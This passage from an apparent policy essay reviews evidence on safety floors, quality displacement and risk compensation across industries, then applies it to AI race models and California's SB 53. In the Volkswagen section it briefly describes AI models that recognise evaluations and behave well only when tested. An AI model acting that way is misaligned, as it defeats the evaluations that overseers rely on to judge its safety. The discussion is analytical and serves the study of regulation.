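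These are managers' accounts of their own motives, and Gunningham and colleagues say they could not measure the strength of social pressure at each mill. They also chose three of the mills for their excellent environmental reputations. Smaller or less conspicuous firms may feel much less pressure. *Unexplored aspects of the social licence for SMEs*, which draws on interviews with 110 small and medium-sized manufacturers, found that such pressure was generally weak and that regulation remained essential. In *Motivating Management*, Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham found that steady inspection and enforcement mattered most in the electroplating and chemical industries, and that small and medium-sized firms worried about them far more than large firms did.

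The mills show that a legal minimum need not become a maximum. The limits may still have discouraged some further cuts in pollution, and neither study can rule this out because neither compared the mills with similar ones that had no limits. The mills also did better than required on pollutants that were named in their permits and measured, so the results offer little evidence about work that rules don't cover.

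### When a floor pushes the best firm higher

Economists have also studied how a minimum standard affects a firm that competes by offering higher quality than its rivals. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, models two firms that choose the quality of their products and then set prices. Higher quality costs more to develop but no more to produce, and some buyers will pay more for it than others. The firms choose different qualities because identical products would lead to a price war.

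A legal minimum forces the weaker firm to improve. This brings it closer to the better firm, which then improves too in order to stay distinct. For example, suppose that developing a product costs half the square of its quality, and that buyers' willingness to pay for a unit of quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without a rule, the firms choose qualities of 0.253 and 0.048. If a rule requires at least 0.08, the better firm raises its quality to 0.260.

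But the better firm does not restore the whole quality gap, so the firms compete harder on price. The better firm's price falls by about 10 percent even though its product has improved, and its profit drops by more than a fifth. The rule helps buyers but hurts the quality leader, which suggests that when a leading AI developer asks for regulation, it has some other benefit in mind.

The best firm's response to a minimum standard depends on how many firms there are. In the three-firm model in Scarpa's *Minimum Quality Standards with More Than Two Firms* (1998), the best firm lowers its quality. Raising the worst firm's quality puts pressure on the middle firm, which improves its product and cuts its price, so the best firm earns less from being better. But with the costs and buyers in the example above, raising the lowest quality by about a quarter reduces the highest by less than a tenth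 of 1 percent.

How firms compete also matters. In Valletti's *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (2000), two firms compete by choosing how much to produce rather than what price to charge, and a mild quality floor makes society as a whole worse off. With the same costs and buyers, the better firm's quality hardly changes, but some of its customers switch to the weaker firm's product.

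So these models give little reason to expect a large ceiling effect or a large improvement by the leader. They also all assume that buyers can see quality before they pay, which matters more than the number of firms. If buyers can't tell a safe product from one that merely complies, a firm gains nothing in the market by exceeding the minimum, and Ronnen's argument doesn't apply.

### When a minimum becomes a maximum

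Firms are most likely to stop at the legal minimum when buyers cannot see the extra quality, liability is weak and speed is highly rewarded. If customers can't see a firm's extra work and victims can't sue successfully, only its own sense of responsibility or public pressure can push it to do more. Public pressure worked on the pulp mills partly because people could see and smell what they did. Outsiders have a harder time objecting when a company quietly stops doing research.

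When speed is strongly rewarded, a firm gives up more by acting on any remaining reasons to exceed the legal minimum. If extra testing could lose the firm its lead, someone will ask why it is doing more than the law requires, and a legal standard makes that question harder to answer.

However, the ceiling effect can look more common than it is when speed is very valuable. Few firms would then have done much more than the minimum even without a rule. Most firms at the legal standard may have improved to meet it rather than cutting back to it, and if so, the rule has made them safer.

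## What did firms in other industries do with the quality that rules left out?

Displacement is hard to study because it happens in work that nobody measures. Researchers need records of something that firms thought outsiders could not see. English hospitals in the 1990s are one of the few good cases, because the government published no death rates for individual hospitals until 1999.

### Hospitals that competed on waiting times

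Before 1991, local health authorities in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) both paid for hospital care and ran the hospitals. The government then separated the two roles to create an "internal market". Hospitals became independent public bodies that sold care to the health authorities and to family doctors who chose to hold a budget for their own patients. *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2000) explains that these doctors could keep any savings if they invested them in their practices, and that a hospital with a deficit looked badly managed.

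The buyers could see what a hospital charged and how long its patients waited, but not how well it treated them. A hospital with many rivals therefore risked losing business if its prices or waiting times were worse than theirs, but not if its care got worse in ways that nobody noticed. Competition gave hospitals the same incentive that a bonus for test scores gives a teacher, which is to put what is measured ahead of what isn't.

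Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, tested whether hospitals had responded this way by looking at deaths after heart attacks. Heart-attack patients rarely choose their hospital, so good hospitals don't record more deaths just because sicker patients seek them out. The researchers compared hospitals with more rivals to those with fewer as government policy changed. Ministers promoted competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then discouraged it. Inner-city hospitals have more rivals and also poorer, sicker patients, but that difference in patients does not change with the policy.

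Competition shortened waiting times and raised heart-attack deaths. In a working version of the paper, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003) reported that the gap in death rates between the most and least competitive areas was widest around 1995, when competition was strongest. Over the whole period, the higher death rates outweighed the improvement from better medical technology, which Hospital Healthcare (2008) put at 7 percent.

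The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Propper and colleagues, who compared hospitals with one another rather than over time in the study from 2000, also found higher death rates where there was more competition. But the death rate was only 0.01 higher at hospitals with a lot of competition than at those with relatively little. That is about a fifth of the standard error of those rates, and they called the effect small.

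Heart-attack deaths are also only one measure of a hospital's work. Since these patients don't shop around, emergency care is where a hospital has least to lose by cutting quality. The 2003 version acknowledges that hospitals might have improved the services they did have to compete for, and that overall quality could even have risen. The researchers also inferred from the pattern of results that managers moved money or staff from emergency care to shorten waiting lists, but no one observed this.

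The hospitals were also responding to buyers rather than to a legal minimum, so the study is better evidence about race pressure than about safety floors. It shows that competition can reduce quality that customers can't see, even in public bodies whose staff presumably want their patients to live.

### The same hospitals with fixed prices

A second attempt at competition had better results. From 2006, NHS patients who needed planned treatment had the right to choose from at least four hospitals, and from 2008 they could go to any qualified provider. By then the government was also phasing in a fixed price for each type of treatment, so hospitals could no longer win business by charging less.

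Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013), in *Death by Market Power*, compared hospitals before and after this reform. Patient choice put little pressure on hospitals with no rivals nearby, so any effect should have been largest where patients had several hospitals within reach. According to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016), heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least. Deaths from all causes showed a similar pattern. The hospitals with more competition achieved this with no detectable increase in spending.

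Propper's *Competition, Incentives and the English NHS* identifies three differences between the reforms. In the 2000s the government set the prices, much more information about quality was public, and hospitals had stronger financial incentives, including the chance for well-run ones to keep their surpluses. All three changed at roughly the same time, so the comparison can't establish how much each one mattered. Propper emphasises information. Patients did start to favour hospitals with shorter waits and better survival records, although heart-attack patients still had no choice. Competition may have helped them too, by leading to better management that improved care throughout the hospital.

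Other researchers doubt that the benefit was so large. A blog post published by the Health Foundation argued that routine hospital records are a poor basis for such claims, partly because they don't fully capture how ill each patient was. In *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018) used records of individual patients from 2002 to 2010 and allowed for different types of heart attack. They found no statistically significant effect on deaths from heart attacks or strokes. Deaths after hip fractures fell by 0.62 percentage points from an average of 3.5 percent, but the true fall could plausibly have been anywhere from almost zero to 1.22 points.

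Planned surgery got worse in some cases. *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS* (Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani, 2020) measured how often patients returned to hospital as emergencies within 28 days. At a hospital with an average number of rivals, the reform raised this rate by 0.57 percentage points after hip replacements and 0.30 points after knee replacements, relative to a hospital with no rivals. Before the reform, the rates were 5.72 and 1.9 percent. Waiting times for both operations also rose. The study found no effect for heart bypass surgery.

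Surprisingly, competition harmed the operations for which hospitals were competing. Moscelli and colleagues think the main reason is that the fixed price was too low. By their rough calculations, hospitals lost more on each hip or knee replacement than on each heart bypass, so they had little reason to attract more hip and knee patients. They also suggest that doctors may have shifted effort from planned operations to emergencies. The department that replaces hips also treats hip fractures, and fewer fracture patients died after the reform.

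If the second explanation is right, this was displacement, but perhaps worthwhile, because most people would accept several readmissions to prevent one death. The 2018 study covered about 10,000 hip-fracture patients a year, so a fall of 0.62 percentage points in the death rate would mean roughly 60 fewer deaths a year. English hospitals performed at least 45,000 hip and 45,000 knee replacements a year for the NHS, so the higher readmission rates would mean about 400 extra readmissions a year. These are crude estimates, and the number of deaths avoided could be close to zero.

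Moscelli and colleagues also found that hospitals with good emergency care did not reliably have good planned care. This weakens every study that uses heart-attack deaths to judge a hospital's overall quality, including the one from the 1990s.

### More nursing, less cleaning

Nursing homes are a closer parallel to a safety floor, because many US states require them to provide a minimum number of hours of nursing care per resident per day. The hours that cleaners, cooks and activities staff work don't count towards this minimum, but their work still affects residents, who can catch infections in a dirty building or lose weight if the food is bad.

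Bowblis and Hyer (2013), in *Nursing Home Staffing Requirements and Input Substitution*, followed US nursing homes from 1999 to 2004, while several states raised their staffing requirements. They compared each home with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between good and bad homes. When a state required more nursing, homes employed fewer housekeeping, food service and activities staff.

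Florida raised its minimum for nursing assistants from 2.3 hours per resident per day in 2002 to 2.6 in 2003 and 2.9 in 2007. In *The Unintended Consequences of Staffing Mandates in Florida Nursing Homes*, Thomas, Hyer, Andel and colleagues (2010) found that homes there also reduced the staff who did not provide direct care. Because the study covers only one state, the law's effect is harder to separate from other changes in Florida at the time, but the result agrees with the national one.

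Neither study establishes whether residents were worse off overall. Chen and Grabowski (2015) come closer in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes*, which examines new standards in California and Ohio. Total nursing hours per resident rose by about 5 percent. Support staffing fell, as in the other studies. The standards counted an hour from a nursing assistant the same as an hour from a registered nurse, who costs much more, so homes met them largely with assistants, and qualified nurses made up a smaller share of nursing hours.

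Despite both kinds of substitution, inspectors found fewer severe violations, and some health problems that need intensive nursing became less common. Similarly, in the original version of the five-developer example, a floor displaced some uncovered work but still reduced the risk. However, Matsudaira (2014) found in *Government Regulation and the Quality of Healthcare* that under California's law, homes with too few staff hired many more without any clear improvement in residents' health. So the evidence that homes cut other staff is stronger than the evidence about how this affected residents.

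A law that required AI developers to spend a certain number of staff hours on testing could cause a shift like the one to cheaper nursing staff. The cheapest way to comply would be to hire junior testers to run routine checks, even if a few experienced researchers would find more problems.

### Childcare centres that closed

Childcare rules commonly limit the number of children per carer and require staff or directors to have some training. They rarely control pay, although pay affects whether good carers stay. In *Unintended Consequences of Child Care Regulations*, Blau (2007) considered whether centres cut back on what the law doesn't regulate.

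A rule that requires more carers can push down their pay. Suppose a childcare centre looks after 24 toddlers with four carers, who each earn $18 an hour. A new rule allows only four children per carer, so the centre needs six carers. If it can't raise fees or save money elsewhere, it can pay them only $12 an hour. It would then meet the rule with carers who are less experienced or more likely to leave. In practice, most centres could raise fees or find savings, and none could pay less than the minimum wage, so pay should fall much less.

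There is better evidence that some centres respond by closing instead. Hotz and Xiao (2011), in *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care in Child Care Markets*, followed individual centres and local markets as states changed their rules. Requiring one fewer child per carer reduced the number of centres by about a tenth, with the losses concentrated in poorer areas. Quality rose mainly in richer areas, as measured partly by whether centres earned a voluntary accreditation.

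This matters for safety because children who lose a place still need care. In *Accidents Will Happen?*, Currie and Hotz (2004) found that young children had fewer accidental injuries when directors of childcare centres were required to have more education. But they also concluded that rules could put other children at greater risk by pricing them out of regulated care. An average for the remaining centres would leave out these children. Likewise, a study of whether an AI law improved safety would have to include developers and users that the law had pushed out of its reach, not just the companies that still complied.

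### Pollution that moves from air to water

US air pollution law lets researchers compare plants that face strict rules with similar plants that don't. Under the Clean Air Act, a county whose air exceeds a federal pollution limit must impose stricter controls on its factories. A factory in a cleaner county can make the same products with fewer restrictions. Many plants must also report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release to air, water and land, so researchers can check whether a plant that cuts its air pollution starts putting more waste in a river.

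In *Estimating Regulation-Induced Substitution*, Greenstone (2003) tested whether iron and steel plants responded to stricter air pollution rules by releasing more pollution to water or land. He found that the rules reduced releases to the air, with little evidence that releases to water or land increased.

Gibson (2019) studied a wider range of plants in *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution* and reached a very different result. When a plant came under stricter air rules, its releases to water rose by 105 percent and its ratio of water to air releases rose by 177 percent. Firms also shifted pollution between sites. When one plant came under stricter rules, the firm's unregulated plants released on average 11 percent more to the air.

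Both results could be right. Steel plants may have fewer ways to move their waste than other factories do. Equipment also matters, since a plant that washes pollutants out of its exhaust gas with water has to dispose of the dirty water, while one that catches dust in a dry filter does not. A study of one industry may also miss an effect that shows up in a larger sample, so Greenstone's finding is not strong evidence that steel plants shifted nothing.

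Gibson's percentages may also make the problem look worse than it is. If a plant releases 100 tonnes to the air and 1 tonne to water, doubling its water releases adds only 1 tonne, which a modest cut in air pollution would outweigh. But a tonne in a river that supplies drinking water might do more harm than a tonne in the air, so judging the overall effect would require estimates of harm rather than weight. Both studies also rely on what plants report about themselves.

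Water pollution was also partly regulated, since factories need permits to discharge waste into rivers. But if a plant discharges far less than its permit allows, as the paper mills did, it can legally discharge more when air rules tighten. A second rule therefore doesn't prevent displacement if firms were already doing better than it requires.

### Cars that were clean only in the laboratory

Crash tests led carmakers to strengthen the side of the car that IIHS tested. Emissions tests in Europe created a similar gap between results in the laboratory and on the road. Until 2017, a new car's official carbon dioxide emissions came from a 20-minute laboratory test with gentle acceleration and an average speed of about 34 km/h. From 2009, European law set targets for each manufacturer's average result in this test, and many countries also based car taxes on the official emissions figures.

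The test let carmakers legally lower their measured fuel use without building better engines. They could choose favourable tyres, test at a convenient temperature and leave the air conditioning off. They could also prioritise technologies that saved more fuel in the test than in ordinary driving, such as systems that switch off the engine when the car stops.

Tietge, Díaz, Mock and colleagues (2016), in *From Laboratory to Road*, compared official figures with the fuel use of about a million cars on the road. Real emissions were about 9 percent higher than the official figure for cars sold in 2001 and 42 percent higher for those sold in 2015. Over the same period, the average official figure for new cars fell by roughly 30 percent, from about 170 to 120 grams per kilometre. Applying the two gaps to these averages implies that emissions on the road fell by only 8 percent, from about 185 to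 170 grams.

Drivers got some of the improvement shown on paper, but most of it did not occur on the road. The comparison is good evidence that the gap grew, but weaker evidence about why, because there was no group of similar European cars without targets or taxes, and some of the growth may have come from changes such as wider use of air conditioning.

Diesel cars had a worse problem with nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. Franco, Posada, German and colleagues (2014), in *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars*, measured 15 recent diesels on the road and found that they emitted on average about seven times the latest European limit. All were types that had passed the laboratory test. Some makers reduced their cars' emissions controls in cool weather and said this protected the engine, a reason European law accepted in some circumstances.

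Volkswagen went further and cheated. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2014) reports emissions from three diesel cars driven on ordinary US roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road too.

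In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using software that recognised emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the US.

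Honest and dishonest carmakers had the same incentive, because emissions controls cost money and can make a car less economical or convenient, and regulators checked them only in the laboratory. But a carmaker that picks the best tyres for a test is following a badly designed rule, whereas Volkswagen pretended to do work that the law required. The BMW shows that meeting the limit on the road was technically possible, so the test made cheating easier but not necessary.

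AI developers are in a similar position if their models can tell when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only in tests could pass a required evaluation even if its developer didn't intend to deceive anyone. That would be harder to detect than Volkswagen's software, because there might be no code written for the purpose.

### How much of the benefit was lost?

These cases differ both in how much quality firms gave up and in how well anyone measured it.

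| Case | What the rule or buyers checked | What they left out | What happened | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English hospitals, 1991–9 | Prices and waiting times | Survival after heart attacks | Waits fell and deaths rose where competition was stronger | Fairly strong on direction, weaker on size |
| English hospitals after 2006 | More information on quality, with fixed prices | Parts of planned surgery | Some emergency deaths fell, but readmissions after hip and knee replacements rose | Moderate, with disagreement about heart attacks |
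| US nursing homes | Hours of nursing care | Support staff and the share of qualified nurses | Nursing hours rose and both of the others fell | Strong on staffing, mixed on residents' health |
| US childcare | Children per carer and training | Pay, and children outside regulated care | Quality rose in some centres and others closed | Fairly strong on closures, weak on pay |
| US factories under air rules | Releases to air | Releases to water and land, and at other plants | Little shift in steel, but a large one across a wider range of plants | Moderate, with conflicting results |
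| European cars and carbon dioxide | Emissions in the laboratory | Emissions on the road | Road emissions fell much less than test results | Strong on the gap, weaker on its cause |
| Volkswagen diesels | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the road | Software turned down the controls outside the test | Very strong, since the company admitted it |

Partial displacement is the most common result. Nursing homes cut support staff but provided more nursing, and factories in Gibson's study released more pollution into water but faced tighter control of their air pollution. The European carbon dioxide rules also had some effect, though much less than the official figures suggested.

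Full displacement, in which the loss is at least as large as the gain, is rare in these studies. The hospitals of the 1990s may be an example, if shorter waits were worth less than the lives lost. Volkswagen's customers and neighbours got little of the benefit suggested by the test results, but that was fraud, not a shift of effort from one kind of work to another. At the other extreme, Greenstone found little or no displacement at steel plants, and heart bypass surgery did not get worse when hospitals faced more competition.

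These cases can't reliably show how common displacement is. Researchers tend to look for side effects where they already suspect them, and a surprising harm is easier to publish than a finding of no effect. Both make displacement look more common than it is. But the worst cases may be missing, because researchers can't study cuts to work that nobody recorded.

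## Do safer products lead people and firms to take more risk?

Even a rule that displaces no other safety work can lose some of its benefit to risk compensation, in which developers respond to a real safety gain by moving faster or taking more risks. The five-developer example couldn't show this because speed carried no risk of its own there.

The basic logic is a multiplication:

total risk = risk per unit of activity × amount of activity

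Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out computer tasks by itself, makes a serious error once in every 1,000 tasks. Customers give it 100,000 tasks a month, so it makes about 100 serious errors. A new safety method cuts the error rate by 40 percent. If nothing else changes, errors fall to 60 a month. If the developer also relaxes its limits on use and the number of tasks grows by 25 percent, errors fall only to 75. They return to 100 if tasks grow by two-thirds, and rise to 120 if tasks double.

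Larger safety gains are harder for increased activity to offset. Activity has to grow by only 11 percent to offset a 10 percent cut in risk per unit of activity, but tenfold to offset a 90 percent cut.

Some risk compensation is reasonable. A driver with better brakes may sensibly give up the extra safety to drive a little faster and get home sooner. Risk compensation is harder to defend when it puts someone else, such as a pedestrian, in more danger.

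### The dispute over US car standards

In the 1960s the US government began to require seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features in new cars. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many people would have died on the roads without these standards, compared that with the number who did, and found no benefit. As he explained in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt* (2016), the standards seemed to have caused more accidents but less harmful ones, and the two effects cancelled out. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died.

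Peltzman published this result in 1975, and other researchers soon challenged it. *Critical Analysis of Peltzman's Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* argued that he had wrongly combined death rates and had not properly accounted for motorcycles. With those problems corrected, his own model showed that regulation had saved lives. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, repeated the analysis with better data and found that drivers compensated little or not at all. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but the engineering benefits of the safety devices were much larger.

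Peltzman now calls his study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He still defends the theory and says his critics mostly dispute the size of the effect rather than its existence.

### Seat belts

Seat-belt laws allow a better test, because US states adopted them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) uses data on belt use and road deaths in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Belts protect people in cars but not pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. If belts made drivers careless, more people outside cars should have died as belt use rose.

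A simple comparison links higher seat belt use to higher death rates, but it is misleading because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. The two can go together even if belts don't change how anyone drives. Cohen and Einav therefore looked only at the changes in belt use that the laws had caused. A law raised belt use by about 22 percentage points if police could stop drivers just for not wearing a belt, and by about 11 points if they could fine only drivers they had stopped for something else.

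This extra belt use reduced deaths among people in cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among people outside them. Some compensation could have gone undetected, but even at the unfavourable end of the statistical range, extra deaths outside cars would cancel only about 20 to 40 percent of the lives saved inside, depending on which of the study's two main models is used.

The laws saved fewer lives than the government expected. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, whereas the official estimate was 5,536. Careless driving that harmed only people in cars could explain part of the difference, but the official estimate may also have been too high. The laws do still seem to save lives. In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson and colleagues (2023) extended the data to 2019 and found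 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among people in cars under the stricter type of law, according to FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in a catalogue of replication studies.

### Airbags and antilock brakes

National and state totals can't show whether the drivers with safer cars are the ones taking more risks. In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) instead surveyed 1,307 individual drivers in Washington State and matched their answers with official accident records for 1992 to 1996. Over that period, 271 of the drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to a car with antilock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking and skidding.

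Cautious people were more likely to choose these features, and the study allowed for this. It found no statistically significant effect of either feature on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

That conclusion goes well beyond the data, which included no measure of how fast or carefully anyone drove and only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. The researchers' best estimate was that airbags reduced the chance of such an injury by about 20 percent, but the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from a 70 percent reduction to a 30 percent increase.

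The paper is also inconsistent about how much airbags should have reduced injuries if driving stayed the same. According to a footnote, government engineers predicted a reduction of up to 40 percent, which would mean that drivers had offset about half of the benefit. But the main text says the engineers predicted 20 percent for injuries and up to 40 percent for deaths. If the main text is right, the best estimate implies that drivers offset none of the benefit.

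Earlier research that Winston and colleagues cite provides more direct evidence. It found that taxi drivers with antilock brakes followed the vehicle in front more closely. This change in behaviour doesn't show whether the taxis became more dangerous overall.

### Racing drivers

Professional racing is a useful case because drivers have a strong reason to use added safety to drive faster. It also avoids some of the difficulties of studying ordinary roads, because researchers could compare the same drivers on the same tracks in similar weather (Insurance Journal, *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, 2007). *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) uses race and accident records from NASCAR, the main US stock-car racing organisation, for 1972 to 1993, a period of major safety improvements.

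NASCAR drivers became slightly more reckless as their cars became safer. A 10 percent improvement in safety led to about 2 percent more reckless driving, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). If that means 2 percent more accidents, each 10 percent less likely to cause an injury, injuries would fall by about 8 percent instead of 10.

Racing drivers may give up so little of the safety gain because a crash can still wreck the car and end their race, even if better protection keeps them from being hurt.

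Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents and put spectators and pit crews in greater danger. In *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, Potter found that Formula One's safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. This suggests that drivers can take enough extra risk to cancel out a safety improvement when speed is valuable enough, but one decade of a small and very dangerous sport is weak evidence of how often that happens.

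Reviews of this research disagree about how common compensation is. Winston and colleagues report that most studies of car safety policy had found some compensation, while Cohen and Einav describe the results as mixed and criticise the methods of many earlier studies. Few of the studies here offer convincing evidence of full compensation. The seat-belt and NASCAR results suggest that people usually keep most of a safety gain, and I give these results more weight than Peltzman's original estimate.

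### When a safety breakthrough makes developers bolder

The best-known economic model of how AI developers might respond to safer methods comes from Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. In the model, developers choose between a safer system and a more capable one that is more likely to beat their rivals. A safety breakthrough lets them build an equally capable system with less risk, but it also makes pursuing extra capability less dangerous. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app, explains in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that competition can wipe out the benefit of the breakthrough.

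A simple invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a single developer chooses a level of capability, x, to maximise

x^0.1 × e^(−hx).

The first term means that more capable systems earn more. The second is the chance of avoiding a disaster, and h is the risk that each unit of capability adds. The developer does best by setting capability, x, to 0.1/h. If h is 0.01, the developer chooses a capability of 10 and faces a 9.5 percent chance of disaster. If a breakthrough cuts h by 40 percent, the developer raises capability to 16.7, and the chance of disaster is still 9.5 percent.

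The result changes if the developer can't raise capability that far. Suppose computing power limits x to 12. The developer goes from 10 to 12 after the breakthrough, and the chance of disaster falls to 6.9 percent. It would have fallen to 5.8 percent if the developer had stayed at 10.

Now suppose five developers compete, and each one's payoff is also multiplied by its share of their total capability. They would all like to go far beyond 12, so they are at the limit even before the breakthrough. Since they can't go any faster, they keep the whole safety gain, and each one's chance of disaster falls from 11.3 to 6.9 percent. The breakthrough helps the reckless developers more than the cautious one, but only because they were already taking more risk.

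Modeling Cooperation draws the same lesson from the full model. Safety improvements always reduce risk when developers are already as capable as is practical. When developers are holding back for safety's sake, a small improvement may just encourage them to push capability further, and only a large one is sure to help. The model assumes that safety research doesn't raise the limit on capability. If it does, developers again offset some of the safety gain by taking more risk.

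Compensation is also weaker when building capability has drawbacks besides disaster risk, as with the racing driver, who still has to worry about wrecking the car. Suppose that, in the example with one developer and no limit, the other drawbacks of each unit of capability originally matter as much to the developer as its risk. Cutting the risk per unit by 40 percent then reduces the combined drawbacks of a unit by only 20 percent. The developer builds 25 percent more capability, and its disaster risk falls by about a quarter.

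### When the added risk exceeds the gain

If a safety improvement cuts the risk per unit of activity by 40 percent, total risk rises only if activity grows by more than two-thirds. Total risk can rise in the model by Trager and colleagues, but only if the safety improvement works equally well at every level of capability and a particular formula decides who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation considers this "highly unlikely" in practice.

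A net increase in risk is easier to imagine when a safety method protects the developer better than it protects everyone else. Suppose the 40 percent cut applies only to failures that cost the developer money, such as errors that drive away customers, while the danger to outsiders still rises in proportion to capability. The developer in the example would again raise capability from 10 to 16.7, so the danger to outsiders would rise by two-thirds. Pit crews and spectators faced a similar problem when NASCAR made its cars safer for drivers.

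A safety gain might also restart a race that had stopped because of the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance and share the risk of a disaster. They can keep racing indefinitely when the risk is low, but not when it is high. A breakthrough that took them from high risk to low could therefore restart the race, and whether they ended up safer would depend on how much faster they advanced.

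These models mostly concern safety methods that reduce the time and money caution takes. A safety floor may work differently, because it requires work that takes time and money developers could have spent on moving faster. This counteracts the tendency to take more risk when products are safer, so a rule that makes AI models safer by slowing their release is less likely to backfire than a safety breakthrough that takes no extra time or money.

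### Do AI developers behave this way?

The argument that AI developers take more risk as their systems become safer rests on models and on comparisons with other fields. None of the works discussed here measures whether a real developer has done so.

The closest evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which tested whether participants' choices between safe and unsafe development depended on the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or their position in the race. As the title indicates, falling behind led to unsafe choices. If real developers also respond mainly to their position, making every developer's models safer might change their behaviour less than the trade-off models predict. But the participants didn't have investors, safety teams or legal departments, so the result is only weak evidence of how real developers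 behave.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that models like these also assume developers choose safety measures by weighing benefits against drawbacks, which they may not do. For example, a company that takes a precaution because its staff insist on it might keep it even when the risk falls. *Information in Risky Technology Races*, which presents a related model, warns against relying too heavily on any one model and calls for testing the assumptions.

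Suppose some AI developers adopted a better way to catch harmful actions by AI agents and others did not. Comparing how much freedom the two groups then gave their agents would be a good test of whether safety improvements lead developers to take more risk. Growth in use alone would not be enough evidence, because developers also give models more to do as the models become more capable.

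## What do the AI rules of 2026 cover, and what do they leave out?

In late 2026 the main AI safety laws in the US and Europe required developers to manage severe risks but left many of the details to them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on rules built around safety frameworks, documents in which developers explain how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. The boundary between covered and uncovered work is therefore unclear, because it depends partly on what each company has written in its framework.

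### A rule that each developer writes for itself

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires each of these companies to write, publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. These include testing models for dangerous abilities, reducing the risks that the tests reveal, using outside evaluators, responding to incidents and securing unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model works and that a thief could use to run a copy.

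A company has to address every subject, but the law doesn't set a standard for any of them. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written shortly before the bill passed, the bill only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Suppose that, in their frameworks, one company promises three weeks of testing for each new model and a rival promises "appropriate" testing. If both test for two weeks, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't.

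This weakens the level-playing-field argument for a safety floor. SB 53 equalises the cost of writing and publishing documents, but not the cost of the safety work they describe. A cautious developer must do the extra work it promises, while its rivals can still get ahead by promising less.

The law also gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its own framework, so a lawyer might well advise it to keep the wording vague. A company can also weaken its framework without anyone's permission, though it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

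Still, a public promise is harder to drop than a private one, because customers, journalists and rival companies can compare frameworks and notice when one gets weaker. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protects employees who work on serious risks if they report dangers or violations. The fines alone are unlikely to deter anyone, since a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company with these duties.

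The freedom that SB 53 gives developers is deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defends it on the grounds that companies hold much of the technical expertise and that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to be confident in fixed standards. What companies disclose can inform better rules later. This is a good reason to start with disclosure, but the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to test a model or check that the company has followed its framework.

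An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of this requirement among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

The cost of complying with SB 53 probably causes little displacement by itself. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported enough. Companies that already do what a law requires need few extra staff to comply with it. A ceiling effect is more plausible, because a developer that promises more than its rivals now takes on legal risk.

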